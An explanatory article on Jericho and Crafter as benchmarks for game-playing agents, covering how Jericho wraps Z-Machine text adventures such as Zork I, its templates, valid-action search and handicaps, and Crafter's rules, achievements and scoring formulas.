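# Jericho and Crafter as tests of language-model agents

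## Text adventures, survival games and the agents that play them

Researchers use Jericho and Crafter to test how well artificial agents play games. Jericho is software that connects a program to text adventures written for human players, such as *Zork I*. Crafter is a small survival game, like Minecraft but simpler, in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and tries to stay alive. When the two were released, researchers mostly trained game-playing programs from scratch, by trial and error. Many of the programs that play them today are language models, which have learned from large amounts of text and often get no practice in either game.

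### The two games

A text adventure, or work of interactive fiction, is played entirely in text. The game prints a description of a place, the player types a short command, and the game prints what happens next. *Zork* began on a mainframe computer at MIT in the late 1970s, according to BetaNews' *Microsoft open sources Infocom's Zork trilogy*. Its developers, inspired by the earlier mainframe game *Colossal Cave Adventure*, founded Infocom to bring *Zork* to home computers in 1980, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Open Sources Zork I, II, and III Source Code*. The full game was too large for those machines, so Infocom split it into three. According to Microsoft, which now owns the games, Infocom wrote them for the Z-Machine, an imaginary computer that a small program can imitate on any real one, so the same "story file" ran on an Apple II or an IBM PC.

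Jericho is an open-source Python framework that loads Z-Machine story files and lets another program type the commands. *Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2019), from Microsoft Research and the Georgia Institute of Technology, introduced it. The conference version (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2020) reports 56 supported games, in genres from dungeon crawl to comedy and horror. In an invented example, the game prints that the player is in a cellar, with stairs leading up and a trunk against the wall. The player types "open trunk" and reads that it is locked. "Go up" leads to a kitchen where a brass key hangs on a hook. The player types "take key", "go down" and "unlock trunk with key", and the game reports that the lid creaks open and the score has risen by five points. If the player had typed "find some way into the trunk", the game would probably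 have replied that it did not understand.

Danijar Hafner, then at Google Research and the University of Toronto, made Crafter and presented it in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2021) as a faster and simpler way to study the problems that Minecraft poses. The screen shows a patch of land from above, nine cells wide and seven high, with the player in the middle. A typical game opens on grass, with a few trees, a cow and some gray stone in view. Icons below the map show the player's health, food, water, rest and inventory. The player collects wood from a tree, places a table and makes a wood pickaxe beside it, which is needed to mine the stone. At night the screen darkens and more zombies appear, and a player without shelter may not survive.

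The table sets the two side by side. An episode is one play-through.

| | Jericho | Crafter |
|---|---|---|
| What the player receives | Text | An image of 64 × 64 pixels |
| What the player can do | Type any command, though the game understands only some | Choose one of 17 actions |
| The world | Fixed, the work of a human author | A new map in every episode |
| What counts as progress | Points, which each game awards in its own way | 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making an iron pickaxe |

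The freedom to type anything is a serious obstacle for a program. Hausknecht and colleagues calculate that a vocabulary of 700 words allows about 240 billion four-word commands (700⁴). Nearly all of them are ungrammatical or useless at any given moment. Jericho therefore comes with optional aids, which its makers call handicaps. These include templates that reduce writing a command to filling in blanks.

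Text adventures have fixed worlds, so a player with a walkthrough (a recorded list of commands that completes the game) can get through most of them without solving anything. Crafter has no equivalent because its forests, lakes and ores are in different places each time, though its rules stay the same from one map to the next.

### Observations, actions and rewards

Most of the vocabulary in this field comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains programs by reward. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) defines an *agent*, in the original sense, as a function that takes an *observation* and returns an *action*. The *environment* takes the action, updates its own state and returns a new observation. In *EMemBench* (2026), a memory test that uses Jericho, the agent sends a line of text such as "take lantern" at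 each step, and Jericho returns the game's reply, a numerical reward, a flag that shows whether the game is over, and some additional data.

The *reward* is the numerical feedback on each action. In a text adventure, it is the points the player has just won or lost. In Crafter, it is mainly +1 for unlocking an achievement for the first time in an episode, with small adjustments for health. The return is the sum of the rewards over an *episode*. A Crafter episode ends when the player's health reaches zero or after 10,000 steps, but experimenters often set a lower cap on steps, called a step budget, to save time and money.

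Neither game shows the agent everything, a condition known as *partial observability*. A Crafter player sees 63 cells of a map that has 4,096, and has to remember where the last lake was. In *Zork I*, as Microsoft Research's *By making text-based games more accessible to RL agents* points out, the player must recall that the lantern needed for exploring underground is back in an earlier location. Hausknecht and colleagues model such a game as a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical description with five parts, (S, T, A, O, R):

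- S is the set of true states of the world, including where the player, the objects and the monsters are.
- A is the set of actions.
- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a turns state s into state s′.
- R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s.
- O is the set of observations, here the texts that the game prints.

The agent sees only the text, not the state s, and many different states can produce the same text. It therefore does better to choose each action based on the whole history so far, cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ), than on the latest observation alone. The rule it uses to choose, π(aₜ | cₜ), is its policy.

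Both environments also involve some chance. A *random seed* is the starting number from which a program derives all its random draws, so the same seed and the same actions produce the same episode. Most of Jericho's adventures are deterministic, but in *Zork I* a thief moves about at random and the number of blows it takes to kill a monster varies. Jericho can fix the seed to remove this randomness. Crafter derives each episode's seed from an initial seed and the episode's number, so every map is new but another laboratory can recreate the whole series from the initial seed.

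*Reinforcement learning* starts with an agent that acts more or less at random. Over many episodes, an algorithm adjusts the agent's parameters so that actions that led to a higher return become more likely. Some methods add a *world model*, a learned simulator that predicts what the environment will do next, so the agent can plan or practice on predictions instead of in the game. DreamerV2, the strongest agent Hafner trained on Crafter, uses a world model. The approach was still in use in 2025, when *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* reported Crafter results after 10 million frames of play.

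### Language models as players

A language model can only take in and produce text, so to play a game it needs a *harness*, the code and prompts that connect it to the game. The model and its harness together make up a *language-model agent*. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that a test of "an agent" is always a test of both, so a score on Jericho or Crafter reflects the harness as well as the model.

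Crafter needs an especially elaborate harness because it presents its world as images. A *vision-language model*, which accepts images as well as text, can take the screen directly, but a text-only model needs a written description. For *SPRING*, Wu, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2023) wrote a program that matches each cell of the screen against the game's icons. It then lists the nearest object of each kind with its distance and direction (a tree five steps to the west, say), followed by the player's health and possessions. The description loses information because it leaves out any second tree, and because the researchers turned off the icon matching at night, when the image is too noisy to read.

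Many later studies use a shared harness instead of writing their own. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) provides one for six games, including Crafter. The harness first gives the model the rules and a list of available actions. Each turn, it describes the current observation in text, the model replies with the name of an action, and the harness converts the name into a game command. If the reply matches no action, the harness reports the error to the model and carries out a default move, such as doing nothing. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) uses the same software to connect its agent to Crafter. *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a suite of text games that includes 54 from Jericho, is designed to have a minimal harness. It forwards the model's reply to the game word for word, and a badly formed command uses up a turn.

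The harness also determines how much of the game's history the model receives. A model's *context window* is the amount of text it can process at once, and the transcript of a long game may exceed it or require a lot of computation to process at every step. Paglieri and colleagues keep the last 16 observations. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026) gives its agents the full history of a Crafter episode, a richer description of the surroundings and a budget of 2,000 actions. Both studies report the share of the 22 achievements that an agent unlocks, but their inputs differ so much that a gap of a few points between their results would be weak evidence of a difference between the models.

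Harnesses often include one of two prompting methods. In ReAct (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), the model writes out its reasoning between actions, and the reasoning stays in its context to guide later actions. In Reflexion (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), the model writes down lessons after a failed attempt and receives them at the start of the next. Both methods work with a frozen model, one whose parameters do not change during the test.

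### From training agents to testing language models

Training agents from scratch in these games took a great deal of play and produced modest results. Hafner gave each agent a million steps in Crafter, and none of the three that learned from reward collected iron. Human experts collected it in 53 of 100 recorded games. On Jericho, Hausknecht and colleagues trained separate agents for each of 32 adventures. Their best method, which was given a list of commands that would work at each moment, averaged 10.7% of the maximum score. They did not test the trained agents on unfamiliar games.

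Part of the difficulty is that such an agent starts with little knowledge of the world. A person who finds a locked chest looks for a key, but in Hausknecht and colleagues' example, an agent without experience of the world has no reason to prefer opening the chest to eating it, and has to find out by trying. Microsoft Research concluded that agents would need better common-sense knowledge to start with before they could rival skilled human players. Language models acquire a good deal of this knowledge from their training text.

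Early results suggested that this knowledge could replace a lot of practice. Yao and colleagues gave a frozen model one or two worked examples of ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, and its success rate was 34 percentage points above that of agents trained by imitation or reinforcement learning. In the SPRING study, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 play Crafter with no training on the game. It earned about as much reward per episode (12.3) as the best trained agent of the time did after a million steps (11.7). However, the harness gave GPT-4 notes on the rules from Hafner's paper, while the trained agent had to learn them from pixels.

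In *SmartPlay*, a set of six games that includes Crafter, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2023) argued that existing tests of language models covered static knowledge, reasoning and conversation but left out long-range planning, chance, spatial reasoning and learning from mistakes. Paglieri and colleagues observed that the tests of agents available by 2024 involved at most a few dozen rounds of interaction, whereas a game of Crafter can take around a thousand. Jericho and Crafter also need little computing power to simulate, which makes tests easier to repeat.

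Another argument for text adventures is that they use ordinary language for both the game's text and the player's commands. Many agent tests require the model to write code or structured function calls, and Cui and colleagues point out that a failure may then come from trouble with the format rather than poor planning. Text adventures still restrict wording somewhat, because the parser (the part of the game that interprets commands) accepts a narrow range of phrasings. In Cui and colleagues' Jericho runs, strong models got a parser error on roughly 7% to 10% of their commands.

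Ready-made models may already have been trained on the games' solutions, a problem that a newly trained agent does not have. Jericho's games are old and heavily documented, and even the source code of the *Zork* trilogy is public, under an open license since 2025. When Cui and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 2026, a summary of its reasoning on the first move of *Zork I* included the words "I know the classic walkthrough". Generated worlds offer some protection, which is one reason that SmartPlay and BALROG favor them. A model cannot have memorized a Crafter map generated at the start of the episode, but its training data may include Hafner's paper, which gives the order in which tools must be made.

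Studies still compare trained agents with language models, though the two do not always play under the same conditions. *Learning to Play Like Humans* (2025) compares language models with three earlier reinforcement-learning agents on Jericho, and notes that the trained agents choose from candidate commands that the game engine supports. These agents never have to work out which commands the game will accept, which is a large part of what makes a text adventure hard.

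## How Jericho turns text adventures into a test

Text adventures are designed for a person typing at a keyboard. Jericho lets researchers use them as tests by providing a program that can enter commands, read the replies, track the score and restart from a known position. It can also extract information from inside the game that a human player never sees. An agent that receives this information has a much easier task than one that gets only the text.

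### One step of play

Jericho runs a game's story file, such as zork1.z5, using an interpreter, a program that imitates the Z-Machine. Infocom designed the Z-Machine in 1979, according to Voxam's *A Specification-Accurate Z-Machine Implementation*. A Python object called FrotzEnv wraps the interpreter. Its reset function starts the game and returns the opening text. Each call to its step function then sends one command and returns the game's reply, the reward, a game-over flag, the total score and the number of moves.

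Hausknecht and colleagues printed a transcript of a trained agent playing *Zork I*, which shows how the game awards points. The game starts in a field beside a white house. The agent opens a mailbox and takes the leaflet inside, for no points. It walks behind the house, opens a window and climbs through. Climbing through is its sixth command and earns 10 points. In the living room, it pushes a rug aside, opens a trap door, and picks up a sword and a lantern. Going down earns another 25 points. The cellar is pitch black, so the agent turns on the lantern, and a few rooms later it takes a painting, for 4 points. After 15 commands it has 39 of the game's 350 points, and a full solution takes about 400 commands.

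An agent can also save the game and return to the same position later. Jericho's *Frotz Environment* documentation page gives an example from *Zork I* in which a program saves the state and attacks a troll. The player's character is beheaded, and the program restores the saved state to try something else. The saved state includes the interpreter's memory and the state of its random-number generator, so repeating the same attack after restoring should produce the same result.

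Saving and restoring the game makes planning possible. In Monte-Carlo tree search, for example, a program tries many continuations from one position before it commits to a move. Saving and restoring also let the agents that Hausknecht and colleagues trained receive a description of the room and a list of their possessions at every step without using up turns. The software entered the commands "look" and "inventory", recorded the replies, and then restored the game.

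### Building commands from templates

The figure of 240 billion possible commands is too low for *Zork I* because it assumes at most four words per command. *Graph Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Natural Language Action Spaces* (Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht, 2020) points out that solving the game takes commands of up to five words. The game's parser recognizes 697 words, so there are 697⁵, or about 164 trillion, possible five-word commands at every step.

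Jericho reduces the number with templates. A template is a command with blanks in it, such as "put ___ in ___". The agent first chooses a template and then chooses a word from the game's vocabulary for each blank. *Zork I* has 237 templates with at most two blanks each, so the number of possible commands is at most:

237 × 697² = 115,136,733

This is about 2,000 times smaller than the four-word space and 1.4 million times smaller than the five-word space. Most of the reduction comes from templates already containing the verb and preposition, which leaves two words to choose instead of four or five. The true number is somewhat lower than 115 million because the formula counts two blanks for every template, and some have one or none.

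The templates come from the game itself. Jericho's makers decompiled each game, converting its compiled code back into a more readable form, and looked for the subroutines that interpret commands. Each template corresponds to one subroutine, which several verbs may share. In Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht's example, "carry", "hold" and "take" are interchangeable, so an agent needs to consider only one of them.

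Jericho also extracts a list of every word a game's parser recognizes, including words for things the player has not yet come across. Without this list, Microsoft Research explains, researchers might give their agent a whole English dictionary, or write a shorter list and leave out a crucial word such as "lantern". Most games process only the first six or nine letters of a word, according to Jericho's quick-start guide, so "northe" can work as well as "northeast".

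A space of 115 million commands is still far too large to explore by trial and error, and most of the commands are nonsense, such as "take north". Hausknecht and colleagues define a valid action as a command that the parser recognizes and that changes the state of the world. They estimate about a hundred valid actions at a typical moment in the 2019 version of their paper, but ten in the 2020 version. The *Zork I* transcript fits the lower figure better, with between 4 and 19 valid actions listed at each of its 19 moves and an average of about 8.

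### The world object tree

Jericho finds the valid actions by checking whether a command changes the world object tree, a data structure that every Z-Machine game uses to record where things are. The text of the game's reply is unreliable for this purpose because a game can describe failure in many different ways.

Every location, item and character in the game, including the player, is an object in the tree. Each object has links to a parent, a child and a sibling. Jericho's documentation page *Object Tree* describes a treasure chest on a sandy beach, with a cutlass and an eye patch inside. The beach is the parent of the chest, the chest is the parent of the cutlass, and the eye patch is the cutlass's sibling. When the player walks onto the beach, the game rearranges the tree so that the player becomes a sibling of the chest. If the player then picks up the cutlass, it becomes a child of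 the player.

Objects also have attributes, which record conditions such as whether a window is open. A program with access to the tree can look up which room the player is in, what is in the room and what the player is carrying, all of which a human player has to work out from the descriptions.

Jericho can condense the tree into a short code, called a hash, that identifies the current position. In *Zork I*, the hash changes when the player walks from the west side of the house to the north side, and the original hash returns when the player walks back. A program can use this to recognize places and situations it has already explored. The game's wandering thief changes the tree on his own, which would also change the hash, so Jericho removes him and similar objects before computing it.

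### Searching for valid actions

With templates, the object tree and the ability to restore a saved game, Jericho can find valid actions by brute force. The procedure that Hausknecht and colleagues give runs as follows:

1. Collect the set P of objects that the player might interact with, either from the noun phrases in the game's text or from the object tree.
2. Start an empty list, Y, for the valid actions.
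3. Save the state of the game, s.
4. Take a template, u, and fill its blanks with a combination of objects from P to make a candidate command, a.
5. Send a to the game and check whether the object tree has changed.
6. If it has, add a to Y.
7. Restore s, so that the next candidate starts from the same position.
8. Repeat steps 4 to 7 for every combination of objects and every template, then return Y.

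Suppose that the player is in the living room of *Zork I* and that P contains five objects: the rug, the trophy case, the sword, the lantern and the leaflet from the mailbox. A template with two blanks produces 5 × 5 = 25 candidates. If all 237 templates had two blanks, the search would have to try 237 × 25 = 5,925 commands. The real number is smaller. The documentation page Jericho's *Template Action Generator* includes commands with no blank ("wake"), one ("turn phone on") and two ("put wallet on keys"). If n₀, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of templates of each kind, the count for five objects is:

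n₀ + 5n₁ + 25n₂

For example, if 40 templates had no blank, 120 had one and 77 had two, there would be 40 + 600 + 1,925 = 2,565 trial commands. Jericho would try all of them between one move of the agent and the next. This makes the game much slower to run, as *Language Decision Transformers with Exponential Tilt for Interactive Text Environments* (2023) notes, although Jericho can spread the work over several processors.

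In the transcript, the list for the living room contains nine commands, including "east", "take all", "turn on lantern", "throw leaflet at lantern" and "push rug". Pushing the rug solves a small puzzle. The room's description mentions a large rug but no trap door, so a human player has to think of moving the rug. An agent that picks at random from the list has a one-in-nine chance of pushing it on its first try.

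Not every command on the list is sensible, so an agent still has to judge which changes to the world are worth making. Beside a chasm in *Zork I*, the list includes "jump". In the dark cellar, it includes "throw lantern at grue" (a grue is a monster that eats people in the dark) and "exit leaflet".

The list can also be incomplete. A game stores some facts in global variables, outside the object tree, and Jericho does not detect the effect of a command that changes only these. The decompiled code of Infocom's *Enchanter*, in IF Archive's *Enchanter 29 860820.reform*, has global variables for the player's thirst and the time of day, and one named "Block_moved". If moving a block set that variable and altered no object, the search would leave the command out, and an agent that could only choose from the list would be unable to move the block, even if the text clearly suggested it. Hausknecht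 and colleagues say that such failures are rare in practice but do not give a rate.

The search also fills the blanks only with objects it has found nearby, so it misses commands that need a word for something else. Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht's own agent normally considers only objects it has already encountered, but they occasionally add random words from the vocabulary in case progress depends on naming something the agent has never seen.

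### The four handicaps

The 2020 paper lists four handicaps. The name has the golfer's sense of help for the weaker player.

| Handicap | What the agent receives | Difficulty it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A description of the location, the player's inventory and the score at every step | Remembering these things, or spending turns to check them |
| Outputs | The game's templates and vocabulary | Guessing which words and sentence patterns the parser accepts |
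| World objects | The object tree | Working out from the text where the player is and which objects are present |
| Valid actions | A list of commands that would change the world | Composing a command at all, since the agent only has to choose one |

Microsoft Research presents the choice of aids as a way for researchers to set the difficulty. The valid-action list makes the largest difference, effectively turning a text adventure into a multiple-choice game. Hausknecht and colleagues acknowledge that it lets an agent avoid generating language, one of the main challenges they built Jericho to study. Cui and colleagues classify such lists as privileged information because a player can't get them within the game. They distinguish this from knowledge a player could pick up by exploring, such as the command patterns that some games print in response to "help".

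Hausknecht and colleagues ask researchers to report which handicaps their agents use, but the meaning of "no handicaps" depends on which version of their paper is used. The 2019 version lists five handicaps, including a fixed random seed and the use of saving and restoring, which the 2020 list omits. The 2019 list does not count the extra inputs. An agent that always meets the thief in the same places because the seed is fixed would have a handicap under the 2019 list but none under the 2020 list.

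It also matters when an agent gets this help. One of the first agents trained with Jericho used the valid-action list during training to steer it toward commands that work, but did not need the list to play afterward. Readers can't tell whether an agent could write a working command on its own if the study reports only that it "used valid actions."

### The games and their points

Jericho supports 56 games, and in each one it can read the score, count the moves and detect changes in the world. The games include Infocom classics such as *Zork* and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, and many later games by amateurs. *System1-Arena* (2026), a benchmark that uses several of them, credits *All Quiet on the Library Front* to Michael S. Phillips (1995) and *The Ludicorp Mystery* to Cal Henderson (2003). The genres are dungeon crawl, science fiction, mystery, comedy and horror. *9:05*, by Adam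 Cadre, begins with a man who has overslept and missed a presentation at work. *Anchorhead* is a horror story in the style of H. P. Lovecraft.

Cui and colleagues leave out *Hollywood Hijinx* and *Theatre* because of crashes and engine errors, so their suite has 54 games. Jericho can also run more than a thousand other Z-Machine games, but without access to their scores. Hausknecht and colleagues propose training agents on these games and then testing them on the supported ones.

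Hausknecht and colleagues sort the 56 games into 18 "possible", 25 "difficult" and 13 "extreme" ones, by what they expected of reinforcement-learning agents in 2019. The possible games tend to reward the player often and require little beyond moving around and handling objects. The extreme ones challenge even skilled human players. The grouping is partly a matter of judgment. *Zork I* is one of the difficult games in the 2019 version of the paper, but the 2020 version discusses it under "moonshots", alongside *Anchorhead*. The table gives figures for nine of the games, including the length of each solution in commands.

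| Game | Group | Length of solution | Average commands per reward | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Acorn Court* | Possible | 17 | 8 | 30 |
| *9:05* | Possible | 22 | 22 | 1 |
| *Detective* | Possible | 51 | 2 | 360 |
| *Zork III* | Difficult | 273 | 39 | 7 |
| *Adventure* | Difficult | 277 | 7 | 350 |
| *Deephome* | Difficult | 327 | 6 | 300 |
| *Zork I* | Difficult | 400 | 9 | 350 |
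| *Anchorhead* | Extreme | 531 | 15 | 100 |
| *Spiritwrak* | Extreme | 1,264 | 21 | 250 |

The scoring in these games was designed to please players and follows no common standard. *Zork I* rewards the player mainly for collecting treasures, with some points along the way. *Deephome* adds a point for every new room, which encourages exploration but can lead an agent into rooms it does not need to visit. *Adventure* starts the player at 36 points and takes points away for a while before adding any, so an agent that learns from reward gets little early sign of progress. *9:05* gives its only reward at the end, for success, so the score does not distinguish a good attempt from a bad one until an agent has finished the game once.

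To compare games with such different scales, researchers usually divide the points earned by the maximum and average the results:

average normalized score = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pointsᵢ / maximumᵢ)

Here N is the number of games. Each game counts equally, so a point is worth more in a game with a lower maximum score. One point in *Zork III*, which has a maximum of 7, is worth 14 percentage points of the game's score, while one point in *Zork I* is worth 0.3. *9:05* can only contribute 0% or 100%. An agent starts *Adventure* with 36 of 350 points, or 10%. Over 30 games, this adds about a third of a percentage point to the average, which is noticeable when the average is low. Scores can also fall below zero, as they did for some of the first agents in *Dragon Adventure*.

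A normalized score is therefore a rough measure of how much of a story the player has completed. The agent in the *Zork I* transcript earned 10% of the maximum score in its first 11 commands by entering the house and going down to the cellar. Earning the remaining 90% takes nearly 400 more commands and involves getting through mazes, fights and darkness.

Researchers who want more control can use TextWorld, which generates simple text games with adjustable difficulty. According to *Affordance Extraction with an External Knowledge Database for Text-Based Simulated Environments* (2022), Jericho's games were meant to entertain people and tend to be more complex and inventive, while the solutions to TextWorld games often seem obvious to human players.

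### The skills that the games call for

Hausknecht and colleagues argue that text adventures especially test an agent's ability to find commands, reason from common sense, and keep track of places and things.

To find a command, the player has to get the grammar right and also work out which verbs make sense with which objects, a problem researchers call affordance extraction. Knowing ordinary English is usually enough, but in Infocom's *Enchanter* trilogy the player casts spells with invented names such as "frotz" and "rezrov". The player has to learn each spell's name and effect during the game and then recognize when to use it.

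Some puzzles require common sense about how ordinary things behave. In *Anchorhead*, the player needs to get in through a second-floor window and can reach it by arranging garbage cans in the alley below. To work this out, the player needs some idea of how high the window is and what a person could stand on. *Zork I* limits how much the player can carry, so the player has to decide what to leave behind. Leaving the lantern would be a mistake because most of the game takes place underground.

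Keeping track of places can be hard, and many human players draw a map as they go. Hausknecht and colleagues call this task Textual-SLAM, after simultaneous localization and mapping, in which a robot maps a building while working out its own position in it. The agent has to judge from the text whether a command has moved it and whether it has been in this room before. It cannot assume that every path runs both ways. In *Zork I*, the trap door slams shut behind the player, and someone bars it. Later the player can climb a chimney from an artist's studio, and reads that getting back down is unlikely. The agent also has to track objects, which may be inside one another, like food in a refrigerator.

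An agent often has to combine these abilities over a long stretch of play. *Anchorhead* gives some of its hints long before the player needs them, so an agent must remember details before it knows what they are for. Other games require the player to give a character orders such as "john, turn off light".

These claims are based on the puzzles themselves. Hausknecht and colleagues did not measure each ability separately, and the score combines them all. An agent that stops gaining points in the cellar of *Zork I* may have failed to light the lantern, lost its way or died in a fight with the troll, and its total could be the same in each case. The handicaps also change what a game tests. An agent given the object tree does not have to work out where it is, and one given the list of valid actions can move the rug without having thought of looking underneath.

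## How Crafter works and how it is scored

Crafter records which of its 22 achievements the player unlocks in each episode, from picking up a sapling to mining a diamond. This gives researchers more detail than a text adventure's single total score. Hafner (2021) outlined the rules in a paper and published the game's code, which contains the exact numbers, such as how quickly the player gets thirsty.

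### The world and the screen

Crafter generates each episode's 64 × 64-cell map with a noise function, a formula whose random values change smoothly from one cell to the next. Terrain of the same kind therefore clumps together into lakes, grassland and mountains. The player always starts on grass in the middle of the map. The mountains contain coal, iron and diamonds, along with caves, tunnels and lava. Coal and iron come in patches, but diamonds appear singly, and a cell of plain rock away from a mountain's edge has a 0.6% chance of becoming a diamond. The code does not check that a map contains a diamond, so a perfect game may be impossible on some maps.

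The player sees only the surrounding 9 × 7 cells. The image is 64 pixels wide, so each cell gets 7 × 7 pixels. Each icon below the map has a small digit showing the amount, and the player can carry up to nine of each item. An agent that plays from the image has to learn to read these digits as well as the map.

With every step, the software also returns exact data that the screen does not show, including the player's coordinates and a map of the whole world. Hafner provides this data for debugging and for research on how well an agent can infer the hidden state of the world, but forbids agents to use it while playing. It is Crafter's counterpart to Jericho's object tree. A text version of the game would give the model privileged information if it included more of this data than the screen shows.

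The 17 actions are:

- do nothing
- move left, right, up or down
- interact with whatever is directly in front
- sleep
- place a stone, a table, a furnace or a plant
- make a pickaxe or a sword out of wood, stone or iron (six actions)

The interact action cuts wood, mines rock, drinks, hits a creature or picks a ripe plant, depending on what the player is facing. To face a tree, the player walks into it. An agent can choose any action at any time, but if it lacks the materials or is standing in the wrong place, the action does nothing and still uses up a step. The difficulty of Crafter therefore lies in choosing well among a few actions hundreds of times in a row, rather than in searching for commands that work, which is what makes Jericho hard.

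### Staying alive

Health, food, water and rest all start at their maximum of 9. Hafner's code lowers the last three at different rates while the player is awake:

| Level | Falls by one every | How the player restores it |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 26 steps | Eating a cow (+6) or a ripe plant (+4) |
| Water | 21 steps | Drinking from a lake (+1 for each action) |
| Rest | 31 steps | Sleeping (+1 about every 11 steps) |

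A player who is awake regains a point of health every 26 steps while all three are above zero, and loses a point every 16 steps while any of them is at zero. A player who stood still from the start would run out of water at step 189 and die at around step 340, even if no monster came near. Only an agent that can keep itself alive can reach the episode's limit of 10,000 steps.

Each day lasts 300 steps. The darkest moment comes at step 210, and for about 125 steps around it the image fills with visual noise, most heavily toward the edges. Zombies live on the grass. The game's target for each grassy block of 12 × 12 cells is no zombies at the brightest time of day and up to three at the darkest. A zombie that comes close takes 2 points of health from a player who is awake and 7 from one who is asleep, so players dig into a mountain or wall themselves in with stones before sleeping.

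Skeletons live in the tunnels and shoot arrows that take 2 health points each. Walking into lava kills the player immediately. A sword kills monsters in fewer blows. A zombie takes five with bare hands, three with a wood sword, two with a stone sword and one with an iron sword.

### The path to a diamond

Mining a diamond takes the longest chain of preparations in the game. Hafner's paper and *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (2023) list the materials for each tool but not the amounts. The amounts below come from the game's data file and match those in *Mars* (2024), which reprints Crafter's settings.

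1. Collect 5 wood from trees, which takes no tools.
2. Place a table, which uses 2 wood.
3. Make a wood pickaxe beside the table, which uses 1 wood.
4. Mine 5 stone and 1 coal with the wood pickaxe.
5. Make a stone pickaxe beside the table, which uses 1 wood and 1 stone.
6. Mine 1 iron with the stone pickaxe.
7. Place a furnace, which uses 4 stone.
8. Make an iron pickaxe beside both the table and the furnace, which uses 1 wood, 1 coal and 1 iron.
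9. Find a diamond and mine it with the iron pickaxe.

The whole chain uses 5 wood, 5 stone, 1 coal and 1 iron. Apart from walking, it takes only 18 actions, so most of a successful game goes into finding things and staying alive. The player can make an iron pickaxe only if the table and furnace are both within one cell, counting diagonals. A player who finds iron a long way from the first table has to walk back or use 2 more wood to build a new one.

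Because the paper omits these amounts, an agent that learns the rules from it would have reason to think it could place a table with 1 wood. The action would fail without any explanation.

The chain unlocks 10 of the 22 achievements. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the achievements as a hierarchy up to eight levels deep, which matches the longest sequence of dependencies: wood, table, wood pickaxe, stone, stone pickaxe, iron, iron pickaxe, diamond.

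The other 12 achievements are making the three swords, placing a stone, drinking, eating a cow, defeating a zombie, defeating a skeleton, waking up, collecting a sapling, planting it and eating the grown plant. Most of these need little preparation. To unlock "wake up", the player has to sleep until rest is back at 9, which takes about a dozen steps if only one point has been lost.

Eating a plant is difficult. Each time the player interacts with grass, there is a 10% chance of getting a sapling. A planted sapling needs more than 300 steps to ripen, and it disappears if a cow or monster is beside it for even one step. The code updates objects only when they are fewer than 18 steps' walk from the player, so the plant stops growing when the player is farther away. *CrafterDojo* (2025), a set of research tools for the game, includes a rules summary for language models that gives the 300-step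 wait but not the distance condition. A model that planted a sapling, went mining on the other side of the map and came back 300 steps later would find the sapling unripe.

### Rewards

The player earns +1 the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode. Collecting a second piece of wood earns nothing, although the player needs five to reach a diamond. The player also loses 0.1 for each point of health lost and earns 0.1 for each point regained.

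The player starts at full health, so the health rewards can never total more than zero over an episode, and they total −0.9 if the player dies. An agent that unlocks 12 achievements and then dies has a return of 12 − 0.9 = 11.1. Hafner points out that rounding the return up gives the number of achievements, here 12. There is no further penalty for dying. Since death lowers the return by less than one achievement adds, the main reason to survive is to have time to unlock more.

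Average progress is the share of Crafter's 22 achievements that an agent unlocks per episode, on average. An agent that unlocks 11 achievements per episode has an average progress of 50%, and a return of a little under 11 if it loses health.

### The Crafter score

Hafner did not want researchers to compare agents by return. He proposed a separate measure, the Crafter score:

S = exp((1/22) × Σᵢ ln(1 + sᵢ)) − 1

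Here sᵢ is the success rate for achievement i, the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocked it at least once. The formula adds 1 to each of the 22 success rates, takes their geometric mean by averaging logarithms, and subtracts 1 from the result. Without the added 1, a single achievement that the agent never unlocked would reduce the score to zero.

Suppose that agent A unlocks the same 11 achievements in every episode and never unlocks the other 11. Agent B unlocks each of the 22 in half of its episodes. Both average 11 achievements per episode, so they have the same average progress, 50%. Their Crafter scores are very different:

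- Agent A: half of the terms are ln(101) and half are ln(1) = 0. The average is ln(101)/2 ≈ 2.31, so S = exp(2.31) − 1 ≈ 9.
- Agent B: every term is ln(51), so S = 51 − 1 = 50.

Hafner wanted this difference because he was interested in how broad an agent's abilities are. In his example, collecting a diamond in 1% of episodes instead of 0% is a meaningful improvement, but collecting wood in 95% instead of 90% is not. But the wood adds 0.05 to the average return, while the diamonds add only 0.01. In the Crafter score, the diamond improvement counts about 13 times as much as the wood improvement. The formula gives more weight to whatever an agent finds difficult, so nobody has to decide in advance which achievements are hard.

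He also had in mind agents that explore without any reward. Such an agent may build a table a few times and then move on to something else. Its return at the end of training would be low, but its success rates would show that it had learned to build tables.

Hafner concedes that the score measures something that agents trained on reward pursue only indirectly, and this can change how they rank. An agent with limited capacity may do best by mastering the easy achievements and ignoring the hard ones, which raises its return but does little for its score. In his results, for example, the agent Rainbow had a higher return than PPO (5.0 against 4.2) but a lower score (4.3 against 4.6).

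Agent A's score of 9% does not mean that it completes 9% of the game, and doubling the score does not necessarily mean unlocking twice as many achievements.

### A million steps of training

In Hafner's original protocol, each agent gets a million steps in the game. That is about 56 hours of play at five steps per second, which is the human speed estimated by Matthews and colleagues, who later rewrote Crafter. Hafner set the limit because a much higher one would turn the test into a comparison of computing resources. The success rates cover every episode in those million steps, including the first ones, in which the agent acts almost at random. An agent that learns quickly therefore scores higher than one that reaches the same level later. For example, an agent that never collects stone in the first half of its episodes and collects it in 80% of the second half has a 40% success rate for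 stone.

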